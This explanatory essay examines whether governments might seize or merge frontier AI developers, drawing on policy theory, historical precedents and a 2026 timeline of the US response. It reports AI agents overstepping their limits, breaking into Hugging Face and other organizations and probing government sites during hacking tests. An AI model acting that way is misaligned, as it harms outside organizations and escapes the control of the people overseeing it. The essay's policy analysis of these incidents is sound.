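# What could make governments take over or merge frontier AI developers, and could they do it in time?

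## What would count as a government takeover or merger of AI developers?

Frontier developers are the companies and agencies that train the most capable AI systems, or ones nearly as capable. In late 2026 the leading ones are mostly private American firms: OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google (through its Google DeepMind lab), Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX (whose AI arm makes the Grok models). Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, supplies much of the hardware they train on. China also has developers, and US export rules restrict the chips they can buy.

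Consolidation means state action that puts frontier AI work under government direction or reduces the number of independent frontier developers. One form is a seizure, in which the state acquires ownership or binding control of a developer, its models or its computers. Another is a merger, which combines two or more developers into one project, whoever owns it.

A government might want a takeover or a merger because each additional developer gives spies another place to steal model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained system. Each developer also has its own management, which can decide alone to skip a safeguard because a rival might skip it first. The developers make part of this argument themselves. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both called for shared limits on an open race that they do not trust themselves or each other to run safely, according to an Axios report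 that Ya Libnan published as *AI leaders beg* (2026).

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared a lightly regulated industry with a US national project, in which the government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards human extinction as a likely result of the present course. They argued that a national project could impose safeguards centrally and keep dangerous systems in fewer hands, and they rated the risk of misuse as low under a national project and high under light regulation. They rated the risk of losing control of the AI as high in both cases, and the risks of war and of a lasting authoritarian regime as higher under the national project. These ratings are the judgment of two people who favor an international halt over either course. Still,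 putting one authority in charge helps much more against thieves and terrorists than against a system that nobody knows how to control.

### The ladder of control

Between leaving the developers alone and running them lie several degrees of state power. From roughly the lightest to the heaviest, they are:

1. Voluntary commitments. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that, as Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reported, asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release. Officials gained no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).
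2. Mandatory testing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a federal law with testing and auditing among its five principles. Government agencies or licensed bodies would examine the models, and a regulator could ban the release of a dangerous one, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) summarized the plan. Drug approval already works this way.
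3. Contracts. The state pays for a product and writes conditions into the deal. Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works built secret aircraft for the US military on these terms and stayed part of a private company.
4. Compulsion. The state gives an order and the company must obey. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese developers that rent restricted chips through data centers abroad, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported. The Defense Production Act (DPA), a law of 1950 that lets the president direct private production for national defense, is a broader instrument of the same kind.
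5. A minority stake. The US government holds part of the chipmaker Intel, an example that Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, set beside reports that India may take a small share of its own developer Sarvam AI.
6. Majority ownership. The US Treasury took most of General Motors in 2009, when the carmaker was bankrupt and cheap. Anthropic is neither: investors put money into it at a valuation of $965 billion before its stock market debut in November, according to Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. Half of the company at that price would cost more than $480 billion.
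7. A forced merger. Britain's Railways Act of 1921 folded about 120 railway companies into four.

The order is rough, because formal powers and actual influence do not always rise together. A passive 5 percent holding gives a government almost no say in what a company trains, and Kalash warned that a state with money in a developer may become less willing to investigate it. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* includes among its proposals a "golden share", which can be tiny and still carry a veto when public safety is at stake. A government can also have influence without any legal instrument. Lau and colleagues recount that Nvidia's board said on November 17 that it did not intend to bring back Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as chief executive, but had reinstated him by November 23, after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors.

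Kalash counted government stakes, subsidies, dependence on state procurement, export controls and security vetoes as nationalization, and concluded that it has already begun. Under such a wide definition, the claim is true but not very informative, since governments do most of these things to aircraft makers and banks. A stricter test is whether officials can direct the frontier work. A compulsory order to hand over a data center would meet that test even if no shares changed hands, but an export rule would not, because it limits sales without directing research.

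### Seizure and merger come apart

A government can take over companies, merge them, or do both. While the US Treasury controlled General Motors, the company still competed with privately owned Ford. A 1921 law merged British railway companies but left them in private hands. The US government did both in 1976, when it set up Conrail out of several bankrupt northeastern railroads.

The same holds for AI. If the US government bought OpenAI tomorrow, five large American rivals would keep racing to train models, with a state-owned company as one of their competitors. Congress could instead order five developers to pool their researchers and chips in one privately owned company. That would end most of the domestic race without the government having to buy shares, and it would give enormous power to whoever ran the combined company.

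Common ownership does not amount to a merger either. Gulf News reported that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, has put money into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which develops Grok. The three remain competitors. A government with a small stake in each would be in much the same position as MGX.

Regulation can reduce the number of AI developers without anyone ordering a merger. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, attacked Amodei's proposals for this reason, arguing that audits and evaluations are fixed costs that small firms, unlike giants, cannot absorb. Advocates of safety rules answer that small models also carry risks, especially models that anyone can download and alter. Sacks may be right about the economics, but his argument concerns small developers, and frontier firms can afford to comply.

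### Soft nationalization and the case against it

Most forms of government control fall short of majority ownership, and in 2024 the researchers Cheng and Katzke argued that the United States would probably not go further. They used the term "soft nationalization" for a process in which government control grows through oversight, contracts, security rules or partial stakes, without full ownership. They expected this control to grow as AI systems improve, reasoning that private American companies lead the field, that advanced AI will affect the balance of military power, and that Washington puts technological superiority near the top of its priorities. They doubted that the government would gather all frontier research into one state program, as in the popular picture of a new Manhattan Project.

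Cheng and Katzke described thirteen sets of policy levers, most of which range from mild to severe. Oversight can range from incident reports to officials stationed permanently inside a company, and control of computing power from a register of chips to public ownership of the data centers. Other levers act on researchers (security clearances, limits on travel), customers, the publication of results, or board seats. Officials can use these levers one at a time and stop when they have what they need. In one of their scenarios, intelligence agencies learn in 2029 that China is building swarms of autonomous drones. The US government responds with clearances for researchers, government directors on company boards, permits for advanced chips and a large military development partnership, but the developers stay private and separate.

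They treated hard nationalization, meaning majority government ownership or control so complete that it amounts to the same, as a last resort, mainly because of its drawbacks. American policymakers tend to credit competition for the country's lead, and a takeover would remove the competitors and their varied approaches. Several frontier laboratories are part of companies worth more than $1 trillion and would be hard to separate from them, and shareholders would fight a takeover. The government would also be buying much that it doesn't need. An administration that wants to keep a model away from China and use it for cyber defense has no need to own a consumer chatbot business. In their one scenario of outright acquisition, set in 2035, the government buys a biotech start-up whose AI makes it easy to design targeted viruses. It then moves the firm's staff into a national agency.

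The opposing view is that in a decisive crisis, governments would proceed despite the obstacles that Cheng and Katzke list, because governments accept great sacrifices when they think national survival is at stake. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted a single government-led project, and Barnett and Scher drew on his account for their national project scenario. On this view, officials would find the money and a legal justification if they became convinced that the first superintelligent system (one far beyond human ability in everything of strategic importance) would determine who dominates the world. Partial control would also be inadequate in such a crisis, because a government director on Meta's board cannot stop a training run at SpaceX, and a contractor can stop working for the government.

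Some people want governments to take over AI developers without waiting for a crisis. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot be left to oligarchs. Adam Thierer responded to such arguments in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He wrote that every technological revolution brings calls for central control, always in the name of safety, security, jobs or shared wealth.

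The crisis argument is a strong case against relying on contracts and board seats, but a weaker case for government ownership. Amodei wants legislation on the grounds that only a law can make every company comply, and a law can do that without changing who owns the companies. If the emergency requires everyone to stop training, binding orders to six firms would be enough. A merger becomes hard to avoid when the aim is to use a limited supply of chips and researchers to build faster than an enemy, or to secure everything valuable in one place. The dispute therefore depends partly on what kind of crisis comes.

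It also depends on how much warning there is. Replying to critics, one of the two authors expected government involvement to build up over two to five years, with officials trying many policy tools. That is a reasonable guess about Washington, but if AI goes from alarming to transformative in less time, officials will have to skip most of the ladder or stay near the bottom of it.

### Why it matters what happens "before"

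Transformative capability is the point at which AI can change the economy, science or military power on a very large scale, but there is no agreed test for it. Barnett and Scher compared the arrival of systems that beat humans at most cognitive tasks with the Industrial Revolution, while a 2025 forecasting workshop used AIR-10, an AI system that speeds up algorithmic AI research tenfold. Forecasts based on these two definitions are about different events, as are prediction markets that define nationalization differently.

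A government that takes control after this point gets a system that others have already designed. Amodei argued that the chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. Developers make many of those decisions before or during training. In November, for example, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen safeguards, UA.News reported. A government that took control a year later could still usefully restrict or retrain the finished model, but it could not change who had built it or what precautions they had taken, and it could not recall weights that someone had already copied.

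The public release date is a poor guide to how much time governments have left to act, because companies use their strongest models internally first. Axios reported in November that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely.

Whether a government can act in time therefore depends on a chain of steps. It starts with a trigger, an event that makes the government willing to do what it would not do before. The decision lag is the time from the trigger to a binding government decision. The control lag is the time from that decision to actual command of the people, models and computers. The integration lag is the time from command to a merged project that works as one. For a merger to be complete before transformative AI arrives, the steps have to fit:

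$$t_{\text{trigger}} + L_{\text{decision}} + L_{\text{control}} + L_{\text{integration}} < t_{\text{transformative}}$$

A government that seizes only one company can skip the time needed to merge several. In an invented example, a trigger occurs in March 2027, and the government takes two months to decide, four to gain command of the developers and twelve to merge them. It would control the developers in September 2027 and have a working joint project in September 2028. If transformative capability arrived at the start of 2028, the government would have taken control in time but would not have finished the merger. Officials can shorten these delays by drafting the orders and vetting the staff in advance.

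The trigger is a problem because it may depend on the same AI advances the government is trying to get ahead of. If only a dramatic jump in capability would make the US government act, the trigger will come late and leave less time for every later step.

As of early December 2026, the US government has neither seized nor merged a frontier AI developer. Congress has passed no law to pace frontier AI since Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, though the Democrats, who won both chambers in November, promise investigations. Trump has set up a Super Intelligence Force under his intelligence director, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), but developers deal with it voluntarily. At a meeting on December 3, for example, the six signatories of a voluntary White House accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according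 to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

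## Have AI accidents and attacks moved governments toward a takeover?

People who work on AI policy have long debated whether governments would act after a "warning shot", a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that shows a larger danger. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) built by OpenAI broke into another company's systems, and Anthropic soon disclosed break-ins by its own models. The US government responded with a voluntary accord and a task force, but did not take over any AI developer.

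### Why some shocks change policy

For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon spent four years interviewing officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington to learn why everyone would suddenly start working on an issue they had ignored. He concluded that three "streams" run largely independently of each other. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a thing government should fix, often because of a disaster or a bad statistic. In the policy stream, specialists draft and argue over solutions for years, mostly out of sight. The political stream consists of elections, the national mood and pressure from organized interests.

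Major change becomes likely when the three meet, which Kingdon called an open policy window. The window closes quickly, because attention moves on, officials feel that a small step has dealt with the problem, or nobody has a workable proposal ready. On this account, a disaster rarely determines the remedy, because officials reach for a proposal that already exists. Kingdon also doubted that a single disaster could advance an issue very far. He thought disasters mattered mainly when they reinforced a worry people already had or formed part of a series.

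In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests greater harm to come, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that damage alone was a poor predictor of what Congress did. A community of scientists and engineers pressed for specific measures on earthquakes, but no comparable group did so for hurricanes. Congress had argued about an oil spill law for more than a decade when the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and President George H. W. Bush signed one 17 months later. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 mostly hardened existing positions, with opponents of nuclear power taking it as proof of the danger and supporters as proof that the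 safety systems had worked.

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs described a ratchet effect, in which government power jumps in a crisis and shrinks afterward but doesn't return to its old path. New agencies acquire staff and clients, and citizens get used to what they would once have resisted. Congress passed the Defense Production Act for the Korean War, and presidents could still use it 70 years later, in the coronavirus pandemic.

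Kingdon and Birkland were explaining policy change in general. A takeover needs something more, namely a reason for the state to run the thing itself when it could regulate it. Adding that to their work gives four questions to ask of any AI incident:

1. Is the harm visible? People outside the field should be able to see who suffered and how badly.
2. Do people attribute it to AI? They might instead blame a careless tester, a criminal or a foreign state.
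3. Is it beyond the reach of milder measures? Audits, fines and reporting rules should have failed already, or be obviously hopeless.
4. Is a plan ready? Somebody should have drafted the order or the statute, and worked out who would run the company the next morning.

A government could act even if one of the answers is no. But each "no" gives a reluctant official an easy way out.

### Airport screening after September 11

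The United States did take over airport passenger screening within weeks of the September 11 attacks in 2001. Until then, airlines were responsible for screening under Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules, and they hired contractors that competed on price. In 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that turnover among screeners exceeded 100 percent a year at many large airports, and that some screeners earned less than the airports' fast-food workers. Congress had told the FAA in 1996 to certify the screening companies, but the rule was still not in force five years later.

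On September 11, 2001, 19 men passed through these checkpoints, hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. Ten days later, the auditors gave Congress several options for reorganizing screening, including a new federal agency and a government corporation. The Senate voted 100 to 0 on October 11 to make the screeners federal employees. President George W. Bush and the Republican leaders of the House preferred federal supervision of contractors, and the House passed a bill along those lines on November 1. House and Senate negotiators mostly adopted the Senate's version, and Bush signed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act on November 19, 69 days after the attacks.

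Getting control took longer. The new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) became responsible for screening on February 17, 2002, 90 days after the president signed the law, but at first it had to keep the old contractors at the checkpoints. Federal screeners took over their first airport, Baltimore-Washington, at the end of April. The law gave the agency one year to staff all commercial airports except five, where a pilot program kept private screeners. The TSA met that deadline, 434 days after the attacks, by hiring more than 40,000 people in a hurry. The cost of its recruiting contract rose from $104 million to more than $700 million, and it later dismissed over a thousand screeners after problems with their background checks.

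The harm from the September 11 attacks was highly visible. The case for blaming private screeners was weaker than people now remember, since FAA rules allowed passengers to carry knives with blades under four inches, and a federal employee applying the same rules could have let the hijackers through too. But the screening companies already had a terrible reputation, and the largest had pleaded guilty the year before in a case about falsified staff records. Milder measures had made no progress for five years, and Congress had written options within days of the attacks.

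The airlines stayed private, and on September 22 Bush signed a law that gave them $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. The government took over only screening, the one function that seemed to have failed. This was easy because screening was low-paid work done under short contracts, and the government could hire its own staff instead of buying the screening companies. The closest equivalent in AI would be federal security staff inside every developer, or a federal agency that runs all the safety tests, with the companies otherwise left as they are.

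### The dispute over warning shots

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicts a single government-led AI project, compared the change of mood he expects in Washington with early 2020, when politicians who had paid little attention to the coronavirus shut down much of the country within weeks and spent trillions of dollars. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has said that the head of a leading AI company made a similar prediction, telling him that governments would regulate only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

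Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew the opposite lesson from the same pandemic in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). Covid killed millions of people, and a laboratory accident was at least a possible cause. Yet governments did not ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or more deadly. Soares regarded the pandemic as a practice run for AI that the world had failed. He expected officials to explain an AI incident away or to respond to it badly. (In May 2025 Trump did order a halt to federal funding for the most dangerous experiments of this kind, five years after the pandemic began.)

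Both men can be right about 2020. Governments acted quickly and at enormous expense against the immediate harm, but slowly against something that might have caused it and might cause the next one. After an AI incident, officials also have to choose whether to address the possible cause or only the immediate harm, and the incident is open to more interpretations than a virus. When an agent breaks into a company, one official may see a product that its maker cannot control, another a botched test, and a third a reason to build stronger AI for defense before China does. The third official would take the warning seriously and respond by speeding up AI development.

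The two sides disagree about whether the reaction to an incident will address the development of uncontrollable systems or only the latest break-in.

### What happened in 2026

The US government was leaning toward lighter oversight before the attack. Trump cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30 before signing his order on June 2, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Ten days later, Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) described a policy of voluntary cooperation that focused on cybersecurity and national security and included little on broader AI safety.

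Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for much of the industry. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during tests going back to April, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident.

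Some of the agents reached government websites. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August, according to MeriTalk (2026), a news site about government technology, which cited a New York Times report. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had probed US government sites.

| Date | Event | Days after the attack ended |
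|---|---|---|
| July 13, 2026 | Attack on Hugging Face ends | 0 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 3 |
| July 20 | OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible | 7 |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses three breaches | 17 |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House accord | 78 |
| October 4 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | 83 |
| October 15 | The Force adopts its charter | 94 |
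| November 3 | Democrats win both chambers of Congress | 113 |
| December 3 | The Force and the companies set their first deadlines | 143 |
| February 12, 2027 | The Force's report is due, counting from the charter | 214 |

The summer's events were a weak focusing event by Birkland's definition in one respect, because the public learned of them piece by piece. Anthropic's breaches began in April and became public at the end of July. The visa applications became news only in October. By the time each story came out, the developer could present a fix along with it.

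Congress first responded with proposals. By September 10, senators from both parties were close to introducing a safety bill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models and were ready to override state AI laws in the same bill. Companies would also owe a "duty of care", and the commerce secretary could demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed their leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, in what *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) called a rare moment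 of agreement.

An official confirmed on September 30 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Press reports say the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, in which case the attack can't have prompted it.

#### The accord

The president acted before Congress did. On September 29, after a meeting at the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI arm signed four commitments. They promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and keep the models from hacking, along with outside evaluation and an independent committee of each board to review the results. Trump called the deal "morally binding" and announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Gold and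 Talcott (2026) had raised the question of enforcement that same day, before the White House released the text, in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*.

Duball traced the latest push for safety to the Hugging Face hack and described the accord as a stopgap for legislation that Trump opposes. Amodei's first call to slow frontier AI development, published on September 12, and continuing disclosures of other incidents also contributed to the push. This fits Kingdon's account, in which one event matters because it belongs to a series.

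Trump's explanation fits Soares's prediction fairly well. He praised the companies for policing themselves and doubted that outsiders could easily inspect such complex models. If someone misused the models, he said, the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with it. That is a sensible response to criminals, but in July a leading American developer was testing its own agents, and no criminal was directing them.

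#### The Force

The Super Intelligence Force has taken a harder line, at least in words. Its chair, the intelligence director Jay Clayton, said on October 17 that developers are responsible when their products hack a website, even if the system acted autonomously. He also told a television program, MeriTalk reported, that the government had immediately instructed Anthropic to help the affected organizations patch their systems. The Force is considering whether to make incident reports mandatory. According to Hindustan Times, its charter covers security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and also requires the group to examine the possible harm from too much regulation.

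The vice chairs run the FTC, the Pentagon's research arm and the federal personnel office, and the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, as Fortune noted. These officials could get a decision made quickly, but so far they have mostly commissioned advice. At its first official meeting, on October 15, the Force asked the president's science and technology council for a risk report covering cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). David Sacks, who attacked Amodei's proposals for audits, co-chairs that council.

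Gold started the 120-day period at the October meeting, which puts the Force's own report in mid-February 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement would make it February 1. Either way, the recommendations will arrive more than six months after the attack, and someone will still have to turn them into an order or a bill.

In November Clayton also became temporary head of the White House cyber office, until the Senate confirms Trump's nominee, according to *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026), a summary of an Axios report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. He now oversees American intelligence, the AI task force and White House cyber policy. That could save time in an emergency, because fewer officials would have to agree, but it also suggests that no top official is working on AI full-time.

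The Justice Department has set up its own task force under a memorandum dated October 13 and released November 5. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* described its purpose as coordinating investigations and protecting American AI from misuse. The memorandum names foreign states, criminal organizations, and individuals or companies that break the law. A developer whose agents hack someone could fall into the last group, but the emphasis is on protecting developers' technology from others.

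On December 3 the Force and the six companies added deadlines to the accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), relaying Semafor, still called it nonbinding. Besides hiring auditors, the companies agreed to form internal teams by December 31 to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. Reuters reported that the board committees will "aim" to meet by that same day. The deadlines make it easier to notice if a company breaks its promise, but the government still has no way to penalize a company that does.

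#### Congress after the election

Political conditions changed in November. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want safety rules even if these slow development, and that Republicans and Democrats hold similar views.

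That may be enough for hearings and modest laws, but probably not to override a presidential veto. If every member votes, an override takes 67 senators and 290 House members. The Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 House members by the count of Lau and colleagues, so they would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 House Republicans. Wiblin thought that would be hard at the present level of concern, though he saw signs that mandatory incident reports and "kill switches" might attract enough votes.

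House members from both parties have founded an AI safety caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI malfunctions and inform Congress's response. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a select panel on AI because it would take jurisdiction from their own committees.

### Too small a shock, or the wrong remedy?

The accord came 78 days after the attack ended, and the airport security law came 69 days after September 11. The Trump administration therefore moved about as fast but reached a much weaker decision.

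The simplest explanation is that the harm was small. There are no reports of deaths, and most Americans had never heard of Hugging Face. The evidence of who was responsible was unusually good, since the developers themselves identified their agents as the intruders. But nobody could claim that milder measures had failed, because Washington had hardly tried any. Someone who expects a takeover after a real disaster can fairly say that 2026 did not test that prediction. The 2001 case supports them on one point, since the president signed a law making airport screeners federal employees after having opposed the idea.

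The other explanation is that governments prefer rules to ownership even when they are alarmed. Much of the evidence is in the bills Congress would have ready if a larger shock came tomorrow. The main one is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June, before the attack. It would require audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Lau and colleagues reported that Democrat Lori Trahan is now reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

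None of the frontier safety and cybersecurity proposals that Crowell & Moring surveyed would have the government buy a developer or merge several. Even the most alarmed members of Congress don't propose this. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. People who think a technology is too dangerous to build have little reason to want the government to own it. When Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, Casar replied that slowing down was not enough and renewed his call for a ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

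After older accidents, too, governments mostly tightened regulation and left companies in private hands. After Three Mile Island, the reactor's owner stayed private and regulators tightened their rules. Within nine months, the nuclear companies had founded an institute to inspect each other's plants, much as AI companies have now promised to let auditors in. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress imposed liability and double-hull requirements on the tanker business but left the ships with their owners. These are a few well-known cases, not a proper sample. Airport screening looks like the exception among them, and even there the government took over only one function.

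These facts suggest that a larger accident would more likely lead to rules than to a takeover. A disaster with many deaths would probably overcome the president's objections to binding law, and officials would then turn to the emergency suspension powers already drafted. Nobody in Congress appears to have a takeover bill ready. This conclusion applies to accidents, where the public wants the danger to stop. A government that wanted the technology for itself would have a different reason to take it, and a suspension order would not help it do so.

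Soares was half right about 2026. Officials did not explain the incidents away, and Clayton told developers plainly that they are responsible. But no one in government has slowed the training of stronger models in response, although OpenAI and Anthropic have paused some of their own work. Washington can restrict a particular model, as it did in June with an order against Anthropic's Fable 5, but it has not used the summer's break-ins as grounds for anything comparable.

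Mandatory incident reporting, which the Force, the FRONTIER Act and several Democratic plans all address, is the measure most likely to result. If Higgs was right about the ratchet, a reporting duty would outlast the alarm that produced it and still apply in the next crisis. In 2026, developers decided when to tell officials and the public what their agents had done. With a legal deadline, the government could learn of an incident within days, and the decision lag could start then.

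## Would a visible jump in capability bring the state in sooner?

A jump in capability, unlike an accident, can make a government want the technology for itself or want to keep it from others, which is closer to a motive for taking over a developer. The jump may be a rival country's public achievement, like the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957, or a domestic company's new system whose power officials come to recognize, like Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026.

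### Sputnik and the merger that made NASA

The Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit on October 4, 1957. Sputnik weighed 184 pounds and did little except transmit a radio signal that amateurs around the world could pick up. Americans had more reason to worry about the rocket, since one powerful enough to reach orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. President Dwight Eisenhower told reporters five days later that the satellite did not add to his worries about national security. In November the Soviets put a dog into orbit. In December the first American attempt to launch a satellite failed when the Navy's Vanguard rocket exploded on the launch pad.

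Eisenhower's defense secretary created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) on February 7, 1958, 126 days after Sputnik's launch. ARPA had no laboratories of its own and ran the Pentagon's space projects by sending money and instructions to the armed services and their contractors. In April the president asked Congress for a civilian space agency, and on July 29, 298 days after the launch, he signed the act that created NASA. NASA opened on October 1, 362 days after the launch, and absorbed other organizations over the next two years.

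| Organization | What happened to it | Days after Sputnik |
|---|---|---|
| National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a federal research body with about 8,000 staff | Became the core of NASA on October 1, 1958 | 362 |
| The Navy's Vanguard satellite team | Joined NASA the same day | 362 |
| Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology ran for the Army | Moved to NASA by an order of December 3, 1958; the university went on running it | 425 |
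| Wernher von Braun's rocket team at the Army Ballistic Missile Agency | Moved to NASA on July 1, 1960 | 1,001 |
| ARPA, the Air Force's missile programs and the spy satellites | Stayed outside | – |
| Private rocket builders such as Convair and Douglas | Stayed private and worked under contract | – |

Everything that NASA absorbed already belonged to the government or worked for it, so Eisenhower could transfer it all by executive order, without buying out shareholders. But the Army, which answered to the president just as NASA did, still held on to von Braun's team for almost three years after Sputnik.

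Sputnik is good evidence that a rival's public success can lead a government to create a new agency and commit a great deal of money within a year. It is much weaker evidence for a takeover of private companies, because Eisenhower left those alone. The US government has no frontier AI laboratory to build a similar agency around. A president who wanted one would first have to acquire a company or hire away its staff.

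### The mild reaction to DeepSeek

AI has had one event that people widely compared to Sputnik. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then the best-known model of this kind, on several tests of mathematics and coding, and anyone could download its weights for free. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, the largest one-day loss any company had ever had. The investor Marc Andreessen called the release AI's Sputnik moment, and Trump called it a wake-up call.

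The government did little. The Navy and several states told their staff not to use DeepSeek's products, and members of Congress introduced a bill to keep its app off all federal devices. In April the Commerce Department began to require licenses for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but the administration relented in July. In November 2024, two months before R1 came out, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a more ambitious plan, a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. Congress still did not take up the plan after R1's release.

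The response was mild partly because R1 had only come close to the American models, whereas in October 1957 the United States had nothing in orbit. American companies also released stronger models within weeks, so officials could leave the competition to them. Because DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips, the obvious remedy was to reduce chip sales to China, which the government could do without intervening in an American developer.

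R1 therefore doesn't show how Washington would respond if China were clearly ahead, especially in something with military uses. That may happen soon. In June 2026, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described China as getting closer to having a competitor to Mythos.

### When a crash program starts to look worthwhile

A government could ignore advanced AI for years and then rush into it within months. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) makes this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as humans in every cognitive domain. Its premise is that money cannot speed up every kind of research. In 1932 the US government could have spent 40 percent of national income on the military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew how to divide the work. By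 1942 physicists had broken the problem into parts, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives, that separate teams could work on at the same time.

Levin and Maas call this later stage a "runway". Before it, a government can't expect to reach AGI within a few years, however much it spends. Once a clear roadmap exists, it can expect that enough money would get it there. It will also suspect that its rivals have noticed the roadmap, and it may start a crash program just to avoid being second, even if it is unsure that the roadmap is right. Levin and Maas therefore expect incentives to shift suddenly, and they warn that a government's past willingness to cooperate on AI is poor evidence of what it will do later.

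For scale, they note that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program each took about 0.4 percent of US national income at their peak. That share was roughly $80 billion a year when they wrote, and would be about $120 billion today.

They propose six signs that the runway has been reached:

1. Researchers can list sub-problems whose solutions would add up to AGI.
2. They can estimate how much performance a given amount of computing power, data or training time will buy.
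3. Progress depends more on equipment, which money can buy in any quantity, than on rare insights.
4. There are several ways around each likely obstacle, so teams can try them in parallel.
5. Experiments give quick results.
6. The people with inside knowledge change their behavior. A laboratory suddenly seeks far more money, or a government turns nationalistic about AI research or puts opaque funding into companies.

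AI research now meets several of these conditions at least in part. For instance, developers can predict fairly well how much a larger training run will reduce a model's errors in predicting text, though this does not tell them how large a run would produce a system that can replace a scientist. Investors' behavior has changed the most. In 2020 Levin and Maas thought the runway still lay ahead, partly because no AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding. In June 2026, *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic alone had recently closed a $65 billion funding round.

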